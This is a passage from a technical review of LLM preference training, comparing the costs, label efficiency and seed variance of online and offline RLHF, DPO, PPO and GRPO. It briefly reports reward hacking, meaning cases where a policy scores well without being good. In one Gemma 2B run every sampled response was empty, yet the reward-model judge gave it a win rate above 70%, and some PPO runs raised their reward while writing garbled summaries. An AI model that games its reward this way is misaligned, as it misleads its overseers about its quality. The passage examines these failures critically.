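Online training performed better in most of the comparisons so far, but it also used more resources. Preference labels cost money when people provide them. Sampling responses takes time because a model generates them one token at a time. Scoring a finished response with a reward model requires running a second model. Sampling, scoring and updating the model's parameters all use accelerator (GPU or TPU) hours and memory.

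| Set-up | New labels during training | Responses sampled during training | Reward-model calls | Large models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | None | None | Policy, reference |
| Semi-online DPO with a reward model | None | Several per prompt, in large batches | One per response | Policy, reference, reward model |
| Fixed-label RLHF with GRPO or RLOO | None | Several per prompt | One per response | Policy, reference, reward model |
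| Fixed-label RLHF with PPO | None | One or more per prompt | One per response | Policy, reference, reward model, critic |
| Fresh-label RLHF | Yes, throughout | At least two per label | One or more per response | As for fixed labels, but the reward model also keeps training |
| Best-of-N | None | None, but N per query in use | N per query in use | Policy, reward model |

Fixed-label RLHF needs no new labels, so DPO and PPO can start from the same human judgments, but PPO uses much more compute. Fresh-label RLHF also requires pausing training while people supply new labels.

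As a rule of thumb, training a model with Adam takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and a frozen model takes 2. For 7-billion-parameter models, DPO therefore needs about 126 GB, GRPO with a reward model 140 GB, and PPO, which also trains a critic, 252 GB. Activations and the text being generated take additional memory.

### Ten times fewer labels at Google DeepMind

Fresh labels are worth paying for if each one improves the model more than a stored label would. Asghari and colleagues report that their best algorithm using fresh labels needed fewer than 20,000 of them to match RLHF with 200,000 fixed labels.

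The experiment used 200,000 prompts from an internal collection to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 1,000 more to choose settings, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied all the preference labels in place of people. It scored both responses in a pair, converted the difference in reward into a Bradley-Terry probability, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The win rate is the average probability that the same reward model gave to the trained model's answer over the SFT model's.

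The experiment compares offline (fixed-label), periodic and online RLHF with a fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration. Like online RLHF, it updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, but it also chooses which pair of responses to have labeled.

Periodic RLHF beats offline RLHF but repeats a lot of training, because it retrains both models from their starting points after each block of 25,600 labels. After eight blocks, it has trained on 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 blocks' worth of labels, 4.5 times as many as a single run on all eight. Updating the models incrementally avoids this repetition.

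All four algorithms use a variant of REINFORCE. For a response $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the policy update is

$$\Big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y\mid X),$$

minus a penalty for moving away from a moving average of the policy's own parameters. Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate that $Y$ would win, and $\epsilon$ is zero except in the two online algorithms.

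Without the small positive $\epsilon$, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge", online runs improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also helped, but gave worse results than the nudge.

Each pair enters the update in both orders. If $p$ is 0.6, the likely winner gets a signal of +0.1 and the likely loser −0.1. Adding an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 changes these to +0.12 and −0.08. The paper doesn't explain why adding $\epsilon$ prevents collapse. Over random samples from the policy, a constant added to every signal cancels out on average, which is why policy-gradient methods can subtract a baseline to reduce variance. But the online algorithms train mostly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses, where the constant may not cancel. Pushing responses down can also cause likelihood displacement, and adding $\epsilon$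 may help by giving the model's own responses a net upward push.

### Choosing which pair to label

Information-directed exploration uses a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The model adds 100 pairs of small networks on top of a shared language model. One network in each pair keeps its random starting weights, and the other learns from the labels. Each pair produces its own reward estimate. Training makes the 100 estimates agree where there are many labels, while the random networks keep them different elsewhere. These networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

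For every prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, which can form 120 pairs. The algorithm picks the pair whose estimated win probability varies most across the 100 versions. If every version estimates 0.5, the variance is zero, and the label would be random and teach the model nothing. If half estimate 0.1 and half estimate 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

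In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral".

### The 1,000-fold figure

The abstract also projects that one million labels would match a billion labels for offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

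$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates $w$ of each algorithm after $n$ labels, with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately, and extended both curves. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

Under this formula, the gain in label efficiency grows as a power of $n$ that depends on the ratio of the two values of $b$. If the ratio is about 2.2, the gain rises from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, but if the ratio is 1.8, it rises only to about 230. The tenfold gain was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain could be wrong by a large factor even if the formula is right.

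### Are the saved labels paid for in generation?

The online algorithms generate many more responses per label. Offline RLHF samples two responses to obtain a label and two more to train the policy on that prompt. The online algorithms sample sixteen for the labeled prompt, then sixteen for a further prompt that needs no label because the reward model ranks the responses. The paper's description also allows a count of reward-model calls and policy-gradient terms:

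| | Offline RLHF, per label | Information-directed, per label | Offline RLHF, 200,000 labels | Information-directed, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | 4 | 32 | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Responses scored by the reward model | 2 | 48 | 400,000 | 960,000 |
| Policy-gradient terms | 2 | 8 | 400,000 | 160,000 |

(The 48 assumes that the algorithm scores the first sixteen responses twice, once to choose the pair and once after the reward model's update.)

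At equal performance, the online algorithm doesn't need extra generation, because it samples eight times as many responses per label but needs less than a tenth of the labels. It makes more than twice as many reward-model calls, but scoring a response is much faster than generating one. At equal numbers of labels, however, it generates eight times as much text.

This also makes offline RLHF a weaker baseline than it could be. It trains on one random pair per prompt, while the online algorithms choose the best and worst of sixteen responses. A fixed-label run could also sample sixteen, since its reward model can rank them without new labels. The paper includes no such run, so some of the tenfold gain may come from more sampling and better pairs instead of fresh labels. The offline update also lacks the nudge.

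Information-directed exploration did better than online RLHF with random pairs. This is a closer comparison because both methods generate the same number of responses. Asghari and colleagues also tried online updates without a reward model. These updates did somewhat better than offline RLHF but were not competitive with their online algorithm.

### How far to trust a simulated labeler

The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the policies, so the win rates measure how well each policy satisfies the simulator's preferences. If the simulator has a weakness, such as a bias toward a certain style, an algorithm that learns its preferences ten times faster may also exploit that weakness sooner and raise its win rate. Asghari and colleagues argue that results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is far more complex than the policies. This complexity makes the simulator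 harder to exploit, but it still applies one fixed set of preferences, while human labelers disagree with each other.

Simulated labels also arrive immediately. Twenty thousand labels in batches of 64 make about 313 updates, each of which has to wait for the previous batch. If people took ten minutes to label each batch, labeling would add more than two days to training. In a fixed-label run, people can label all the data in parallel before training starts.

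Other groups can't easily check the result. The prompts are internal, and the paper says it does not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the work. It leaves out the size of the nudge and the learning rates, and doesn't describe any repeated runs with other seeds.

### Random pairs against active selection

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO and found little benefit. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. In each setting, the same model, either a reward model or a GPT-5 model, provided the labels and judged the win rate against the SFT model. They ran every setting with three seeds and measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model.

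Their active method first selects the prompts on which the policy's output is most uncertain, and then, among those, the pairs whose implicit DPO rewards differ most. The table shows some of their results, with the mean and standard deviation over seeds. Win rates are in percent, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Labels and judge | Task and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
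|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork reward model | Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Beaver reward model | Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa reward model | Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

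Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in all six settings that used GPT-5 models as labelers, by 3 to 19 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection is mainly useful for preventing collapse in fragile models such as Gemma 2B. But in the last row, the actively trained model is the one with the large drop in accuracy. Neither case supports a general rule, given three seeds and standard deviations of 20 points or more.

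Active selection was also slow. A full cycle of generating, selecting and updating took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, so active selection would have to save enough labels to be worth 20 times as much computing time.

These results don't contradict the tenfold gain at Google DeepMind. Both arms of Oh and colleagues' experiment use fresh labels, so it tests only the choice of pairs. The selection rules are also nearly opposite. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy is already confident about the winner, whereas Asghari and colleagues look for pairs on which their 100 reward estimates disagree. Their rule takes little compute, because the small networks share one pass through the language model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* still shows that random pairs are a necessary baseline for any method meant to choose better ones.

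It also shows what can happen when the labeler is the judge. In one Gemma 2B run with the Beaver reward model, responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver is a far weaker judge than a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a second, independent judge would have caught such a failure in either experiment.

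### What theory predicts about labels

Theoretical work explains the value of fresh data through coverage, or how well the training data represent the responses a good policy would write. If the best policy gives a response a probability of 50% and the policy that generated the data gives it 0.1%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 500. The larger this ratio, the more samples it takes to learn about that response.

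Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every possible policy. Fixed-label RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, again because it applies its KL penalty to fresh samples. A DPO-trained policy can end up infinitely far from the reference.

The weaker condition is still hard to meet. A policy 5 nats from the reference could give a response a 50% probability, as much as $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times its probability under the reference.

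HyPO uses the DPO loss on stored pairs and samples fresh responses only to control the KL divergence, so it requires extra sampling but no extra labels or reward-model calls. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on Reddit summaries, where it had a higher GPT-4 win rate and a smaller KL divergence. HyPO would be a useful extra baseline for measuring how much of the online advantage comes from the KL penalty alone.

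*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* derives a much larger advantage for fresh labels. To bring the policy's parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best ones, on-policy DPO needs a number of labels proportional to $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ measures coverage. Any method that learns only from the initial policy's responses needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, that is $2.3C$ labels versus $100C$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and $4.6C$ versus $10{,}000C$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. On-policy DPO needs fewer labels because each batch improves the policy, which then generates more informative pairs for the next batch.

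The proof assumes that the policy class is simple and that labels are drawn from the true preferences in every round. It therefore applies to training with fresh labels and doesn't explain why RLHF with a fixed set of labels beats DPO.

The theoretical case for choosing pairs actively is less clear. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an online learner can follow its current best estimate, with no exploration bonus, and its total shortfall still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. That rate is as good as earlier methods achieved with such bonuses. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, the value in their simulations, and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A better choice of pairs could still save many labels in practice without changing the rate.

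### PPO and DPO on the same data at Ai2

For the cost in compute, the most detailed older comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with both methods. For each of five datasets, DPO and PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmarks, where the SFT model scores 56.8:

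| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest lead was in coding (2.9 points), and it trailed by 2.5 points in truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, but only because it scored 12 points higher on Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets together, it was slightly less safe than DPO.

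The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried. It scored 61.0 with UltraFeedback and 58.1 with Anthropic's full dialogue set, which has more than twice as many pairs. A developer who could afford only one improvement would have gained more from better pairs than from PPO. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by one of the co-authors, mentions private claims from industry that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average. Ivison and colleagues found no gain that large.

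A bigger reward model also helped PPO very little. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on grade-school math rose from 53% to 58%. With best-of-16, the same change nearly doubled the improvement over the SFT model on tasks with long answers, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. A larger reward model may therefore make best-of-N a much stronger baseline but hardly change PPO.

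On UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues trained PPO for three days on a pod of 256 TPUs, after about 10 hours of reward-model training. DPO took 9 hours, so PPO took roughly nine times as long with reward-model training included. They did not formally measure the compute of each method, and they used pods of two sizes without specifying which one DPO ran on.

More than 95% of PPO's time went into generating responses. Much of this was idle hardware, because a batch of 64 prompts is small for so many chips. Ivison and colleagues tried larger batches, which also meant that the model trained on slightly older responses:

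| PPO on UltraFeedback | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts per batch | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 prompts per batch | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 prompts, two responses each | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 prompts, four responses each | 32 hours | 61.4 |

Not counting the reward model, the 12-hour run took little more time than DPO, but its score was about the same as DPO's 61.0. PPO's lead therefore depended on the slow version. The first row is half a point below the earlier result of 62.2, although Ivison and colleagues describe the set-up as the same. With differences this small, the table can't show exactly how much performance the faster runs lost.

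### Costs in 2026

Text-generation software has improved since 2024, but online training still takes a lot of compute. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates 152 GPU-hours for a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight H200 GPUs, with peak memory of 89 GiB per GPU. The run samples 512 responses per step for 900 steps, or about 460,000 in total, and each takes a little over one GPU-second to generate and train on.

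*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that offline training of Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO took 4 hours and 20 minutes on four A100s, or about 17 GPU-hours. The GRPO run used almost nine times as many GPU-hours, on faster GPUs. The two runs differ in model, data and purpose, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

The compute needed for online RLHF depends largely on the number of responses sampled per prompt. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), doubling the responses in a GRPO run on 64 H100s raised the training time from 61 to 119 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 93 to 173 hours for one with 9 billion. An online baseline with 16 responses per prompt may therefore need several times as much compute as one with four, even if both are listed as GRPO in a results table.

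A reward model adds a smaller but noticeable amount of compute. *Range-GRPO* (2026) lists it separately for one of its baselines, which reserved one of five GPUs for the reward model throughout training and spent 2.6 of the 19 total hours preparing it.

Whether labels or compute matter more depends on whether humans or a reward model supply the labels. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 152-hour GRPO run costs about $455, or a tenth of a cent per response. If a human label costs $1, the 180,000 labels saved in the Google DeepMind experiment would be worth $180,000, much more than even a large increase in sampling would cost. When a reward model supplies the labels, each one costs a fraction of a cent, so saving them is worth very little.

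In that case, the comparison should give both methods equal compute. The GPU-hours of that one GRPO run would cover almost nine DPO runs, which is enough to search over $\beta$ and the learning rate and repeat the best setting with new seeds. A comparison that runs each method only once leaves most of DPO's share of the compute unused.

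## Variation between training runs: twenty DPO variants with five seeds

Two runs of the same method can finish several points apart when only the seed differs. Most of the comparisons so far used one run per method, and their error bars cover only the choice of test prompts. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) measures the variation between runs. This single-author preprint covers about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, with five seeds each.

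The runs used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems. The score is the percentage of the 1,319 test problems that the model answered correctly. Li didn't tune the variants. The 100 runs took only about 30 GPU-hours on H100s.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
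|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.0189 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.0614 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.0934 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.6211 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.1145 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.0204 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven of the 19 variants have a higher average than DPO, but none is significantly better in Li's test. Only SimPO differs significantly, and it is worse. Li concludes that changing the loss changes the score by about 1 point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

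### The test of ORPO against DPO

Li used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the two methods to vary by different amounts. For ORPO and DPO, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5} + \frac{2.27^2}{5}} = \sqrt{0.072 + 1.031} = 1.05.$$

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from DPO's runs. The difference of 4.12 points is 3.92 standard errors. If the standard deviations were known exactly, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 10,000 experiments. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the test uses a t-distribution with wider tails. The width depends on the degrees of freedom:

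$$\frac{(0.072 + 1.031)^2}{0.072^2/4 + 1.031^2/4} \approx 4.6.$$

With 4.6 degrees of freedom, the probability of a difference of at least 3.92 standard errors in either direction is 0.013, as Li reports.

Li ran 19 tests, so even if every variant were exactly as good as DPO, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the 0.05 threshold by 19, which gives 0.0026. ORPO's p-value is below 0.05, which would usually count as significant in a single test, but it is above the corrected threshold. With the same standard deviations, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.3 points to pass.

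ORPO may still be better than DPO despite failing this test, since the 95% interval for its lead, without the correction, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among accepted results. With that limit set at 10%, ORPO and DPOP would both count as better than DPO. Both leads might disappear after tuning, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO and DPO practically equal on mathematics when both were tuned.

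### What five seeds can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Li claims 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, and equates that difference with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The two figures match only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points, but DPO's is 2.27. Even detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power would require 26 runs per method. With five runs, the power is about 20%.

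A standard formula gives the approximate number of seeds per method:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the true difference. For a significance level of 5% and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting 1 point with $\sigma = 2.27$ takes about 81 seeds per method, or about 153 with the Bonferroni threshold.

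The formula is too optimistic for very small samples. An exact calculation, assuming that both methods vary as much as DPO, gives these values for five seeds:

| Significance threshold | Difference detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 points | about 10% |
| 0.0026 | 7.8 points | about 1% |

The experiment could therefore detect only very large effects. It is good evidence that none of the variants, at these settings, beats DPO by 10 points or more, but it can't distinguish a loss that adds 3 points from one that adds nothing. In a separate comparison in the same preprint, IPO beat DPO with each of three seeds, by 2.7 to 3.8 points.

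### SimPO with a very small β

Li trained SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. This $\beta$ is at least 20 times smaller than the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. Li describes the preprint's settings as published defaults, which is incorrect for SimPO.

The difference matters because SimPO's loss sets a target gap of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the target is 0.25 nats, so a typical token in the chosen response would be about 1.3 times as probable as one in the rejected response. At $\beta = 0.1$ with the same $\gamma$, the target is 5 nats, a ratio of about 150.

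The size of SimPO's update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $g$ is the current gap. For a pair with no gap, this weight is 0.62 at both $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Once the gap reaches 2 nats per token, the weight falls to 0.03 at $\beta = 2$ but only to 0.57 at $\beta = 0.1$. Li's runs therefore kept pushing apart responses that the model already ranked correctly, much like unlikelihood training.

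In their tuned comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO's best $\beta$ in mathematics was 20, which is 200 times the value Li used. The one significant result among the 19 tests is therefore evidence about a poor $\beta$ setting rather than about SimPO itself.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Li also found a bug that had made runs with different seeds identical. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which decides the order of the training examples, has its own seed. That seed defaults to 0, and Li's code never changed it. The models started from the same pretrained weights and nothing else in the offline runs was random, so changing the run's seed had no effect. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18 with all three seeds.

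A standard deviation of zero over three seeds looks like great precision, but it was really one run repeated three times. After correcting the code, Li retrained five methods:

| Method | Before the fix | After the fix, three seeds | Average after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
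| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

DPO and SimPO scored lower in every new run than with the original data order, so that order had favored them. The range of scores across DPO, IPO and KTO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2. Li's estimate that the loss function accounts for about 1 point appears to come from the earlier range.

It is less clear whether the bug affected the table of twenty losses. According to the preprint's appendix, 12 of the 20 losses each ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, which Li attributes to the sampler. If a loss's five runs were identical, their test scores should be too, because the evaluation always picks the most probable token. Yet the test scores for all 20 losses have a standard deviation of at least 0.6 across seeds.

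The averages suggest that the scores come from runs that differed. DPO's 49.76 and SimPO's 38.23 in the large table are close to their averages after the fix and far from the earlier scores. The remark about identical losses may describe an older batch of runs, but the preprint doesn't resolve the contradiction. The p-values are provisional until someone checks the individual runs, because the t-test assumes five independent runs per method.

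The two estimates of DPO's standard deviation also differ, at 0.75 for the three corrected runs and 2.27 for the five runs in the large table. (Li gives 0.61 for the corrected runs, having divided by the number of runs instead of one less.) This difference is not surprising with so few runs, since the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.4 to 4.7 for the first estimate and 1.4 to 6.5 for the second.

### The online result and the reversal at 7B

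SGRPO, a version of GRPO, scored highest on the 1.5B model, with 58.0% and a standard deviation of 0.57 over three seeds. It beat DPO by 8.9 points, or about 16 standard errors, so variation between seeds can't explain its lead. The p-value is still below 0.001 when the more variable five-seed DPO results are used instead. But GSM8K answers are checkable and SGRPO ran without a KL penalty, so this result is weak evidence about RLHF with a learned reward model.

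One SGRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours and one DPO run took 0.33, so the compute for one SGRPO run is enough for eight DPO seeds. On the 0.5B model, SGRPO used about 90 times as many GPU-hours as DPO and scored 1.5 points lower.

The choice of online algorithm affected scores more than the choice of seed did. GSPO and CISPO, two other versions of GRPO, scored 39.6% and 5.2% on the 1.5B model, although Li took both scores from checkpoints after one of three epochs. If GSPO had been the only online baseline, DPO would have beaten it by more than 9 points.

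The ranking of the offline methods at 7B is almost the reverse of their ranking at 1.5B. The "strict" score counts only answers in the requested format, while the "flexible" score also accepts other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
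| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO moves from last place to first on the strict score but comes fourth on the flexible one. Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of well-formatted answers, but an answer in the right format should normally pass both checks. The gap may instead mean that the model often wrote more numbers after its answer, which made correct answers fail the flexible check.

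The 7B results also amount to one run per method. Li lists two seeds for each, but the standard deviations the preprint gives at this size are all 0.0, which is what the sampler bug would produce. SFT scores 7.4 points below DPO, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could be chance if 7B runs vary as much as the 1.5B ones.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters, but updated all parameters of the smaller models. At 3B, the two methods gave similar scores, and Li concludes that model size caused the reversal. But the 3B starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, so the strict scores in that check mostly reflect formatting. The paper includes no 7B model with all parameters trained for comparison, and no online run at 3B or 7B.

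### Why online training is noisy

Offline DPO runs with different seeds train on the same responses and labels, and usually only the order differs. In online training, the seed also affects the responses the model generates. A different response in the first batch leads to a different update, which changes the responses in the next batch, and the runs diverge.

*WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs with different seeds for a model that locates buttons and other items on a screen. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used for training, their order and the random sampling of responses. All three runs started from the same weights, and evaluation involved no sampling, but the scores still differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test.

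The reward model also adds variation. Huang and colleagues trained their summarization reward models with four seeds at each of three sizes. Accuracy on Reddit summaries varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. On news articles, which were not in the reward models' training data, the smallest model's standard deviation was 1.3 points. Reward models with similar accuracy on familiar text can thus differ more on unfamiliar text, which a policy keeps producing as it trains.

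Their scales differed too. The standard deviation of the 2.8B reward models' scores over responses averaged 1.36 and varied by about 15% between seeds. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so widening the spread of scores by 15% has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ by 13%. Runs with the same listed $\beta$ may therefore have KL penalties of different effective strength.

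A reward model can also assign higher or lower scores overall. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Adding a constant normally doesn't change the optimal policy, but their pipeline gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that never ended. Without the shift, that fixed score would have been a severe penalty with one seed's reward model and a mild one with another's.

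### Noise in the policy gradient

Policy-gradient updates are noisy even if every reward is exact. Suppose a model chooses between two responses, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of A to $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$, the two are equally likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The update multiplies the sampled response's gradient by its reward minus $b$, the variance-reduction baseline.

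| Value subtracted | Update if the model samples A | Update if it samples B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| $b = 10$ | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| $b = 10.5$ | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average update is 0.25, the true gradient of the expected reward, with or without a variance-reduction baseline. Without one, a single sample gives either 5.5 or −5, so the model moves in the wrong direction half the time, and reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient would take 441 samples. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward gives the exact gradient from a single sample.

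Subtracting a constant leaves the average unchanged because probabilities sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = b\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The variance falls to zero only because this example has two equally likely responses. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, and no single $b$ removes all the noise. The algorithm also has to estimate $b$, which PPO's critic does for each token. Huang and colleagues initialize the critic from the reward model so that its first predictions are already useful.

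RLOO and GRPO estimate $b$ from other samples instead. Suppose RLOO draws two responses in the example. If both are A or both are B, their rewards are equal and cancel, so the update is zero. If it draws one of each, the weights are +1 and −1, and the average update is 0.5. Since this happens half the time, the update is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With two samples and no subtraction, the standard deviation would be 3.7.

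GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the definition used in *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Rewards of 11 and 10 then become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 10.01 and 10. If the reward model's errors are around 0.1, the second ranking is almost random, but it produces just as large an update as the first. GRPO can therefore amplify a reward model's noise on responses of nearly equal quality.

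### How much PPO and GRPO runs vary

With PPO, the most serious variation is a run that fails completely. Huang and colleagues found that two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models moved about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. Both reached a higher RLHF reward than the other runs, so PPO had succeeded in increasing the reward. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some summaries consisted of words run together without spaces. A team that ran only one seed might have published one of these runs as its PPO baseline, or gotten a normal run and never discovered the problem.

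Recent papers report the variation between runs for several kinds of reinforcement learning. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) covers mathematics, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers programming, and *SD-Search* (2026) covers question answering with a search engine. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closest to online RLHF because it uses a reward model to train on both mathematics and chat. However, it has only two runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a general figure for post-training with reinforcement learning.

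| Source | Training | Seeds | Variation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO, 1.5B and 7B | 3 | Standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.44 |
| Li | SGRPO, 1.5B | 3 | Standard deviation of 0.57 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning on code, 7B and 32B | 3 | Standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 at 7B, up to about 0.5 at 32B |
| *SD-Search* | Reinforcement learning for search, 3B | 5 | Standard deviation of 0.8 |
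| *Where and What to Reward?* | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 2 | Up to 2.1 apart, but 4.0 on one benchmark |
| *What Broke & Why* | Reinforcement learning after pretraining | – | Standard deviation of about 5 |

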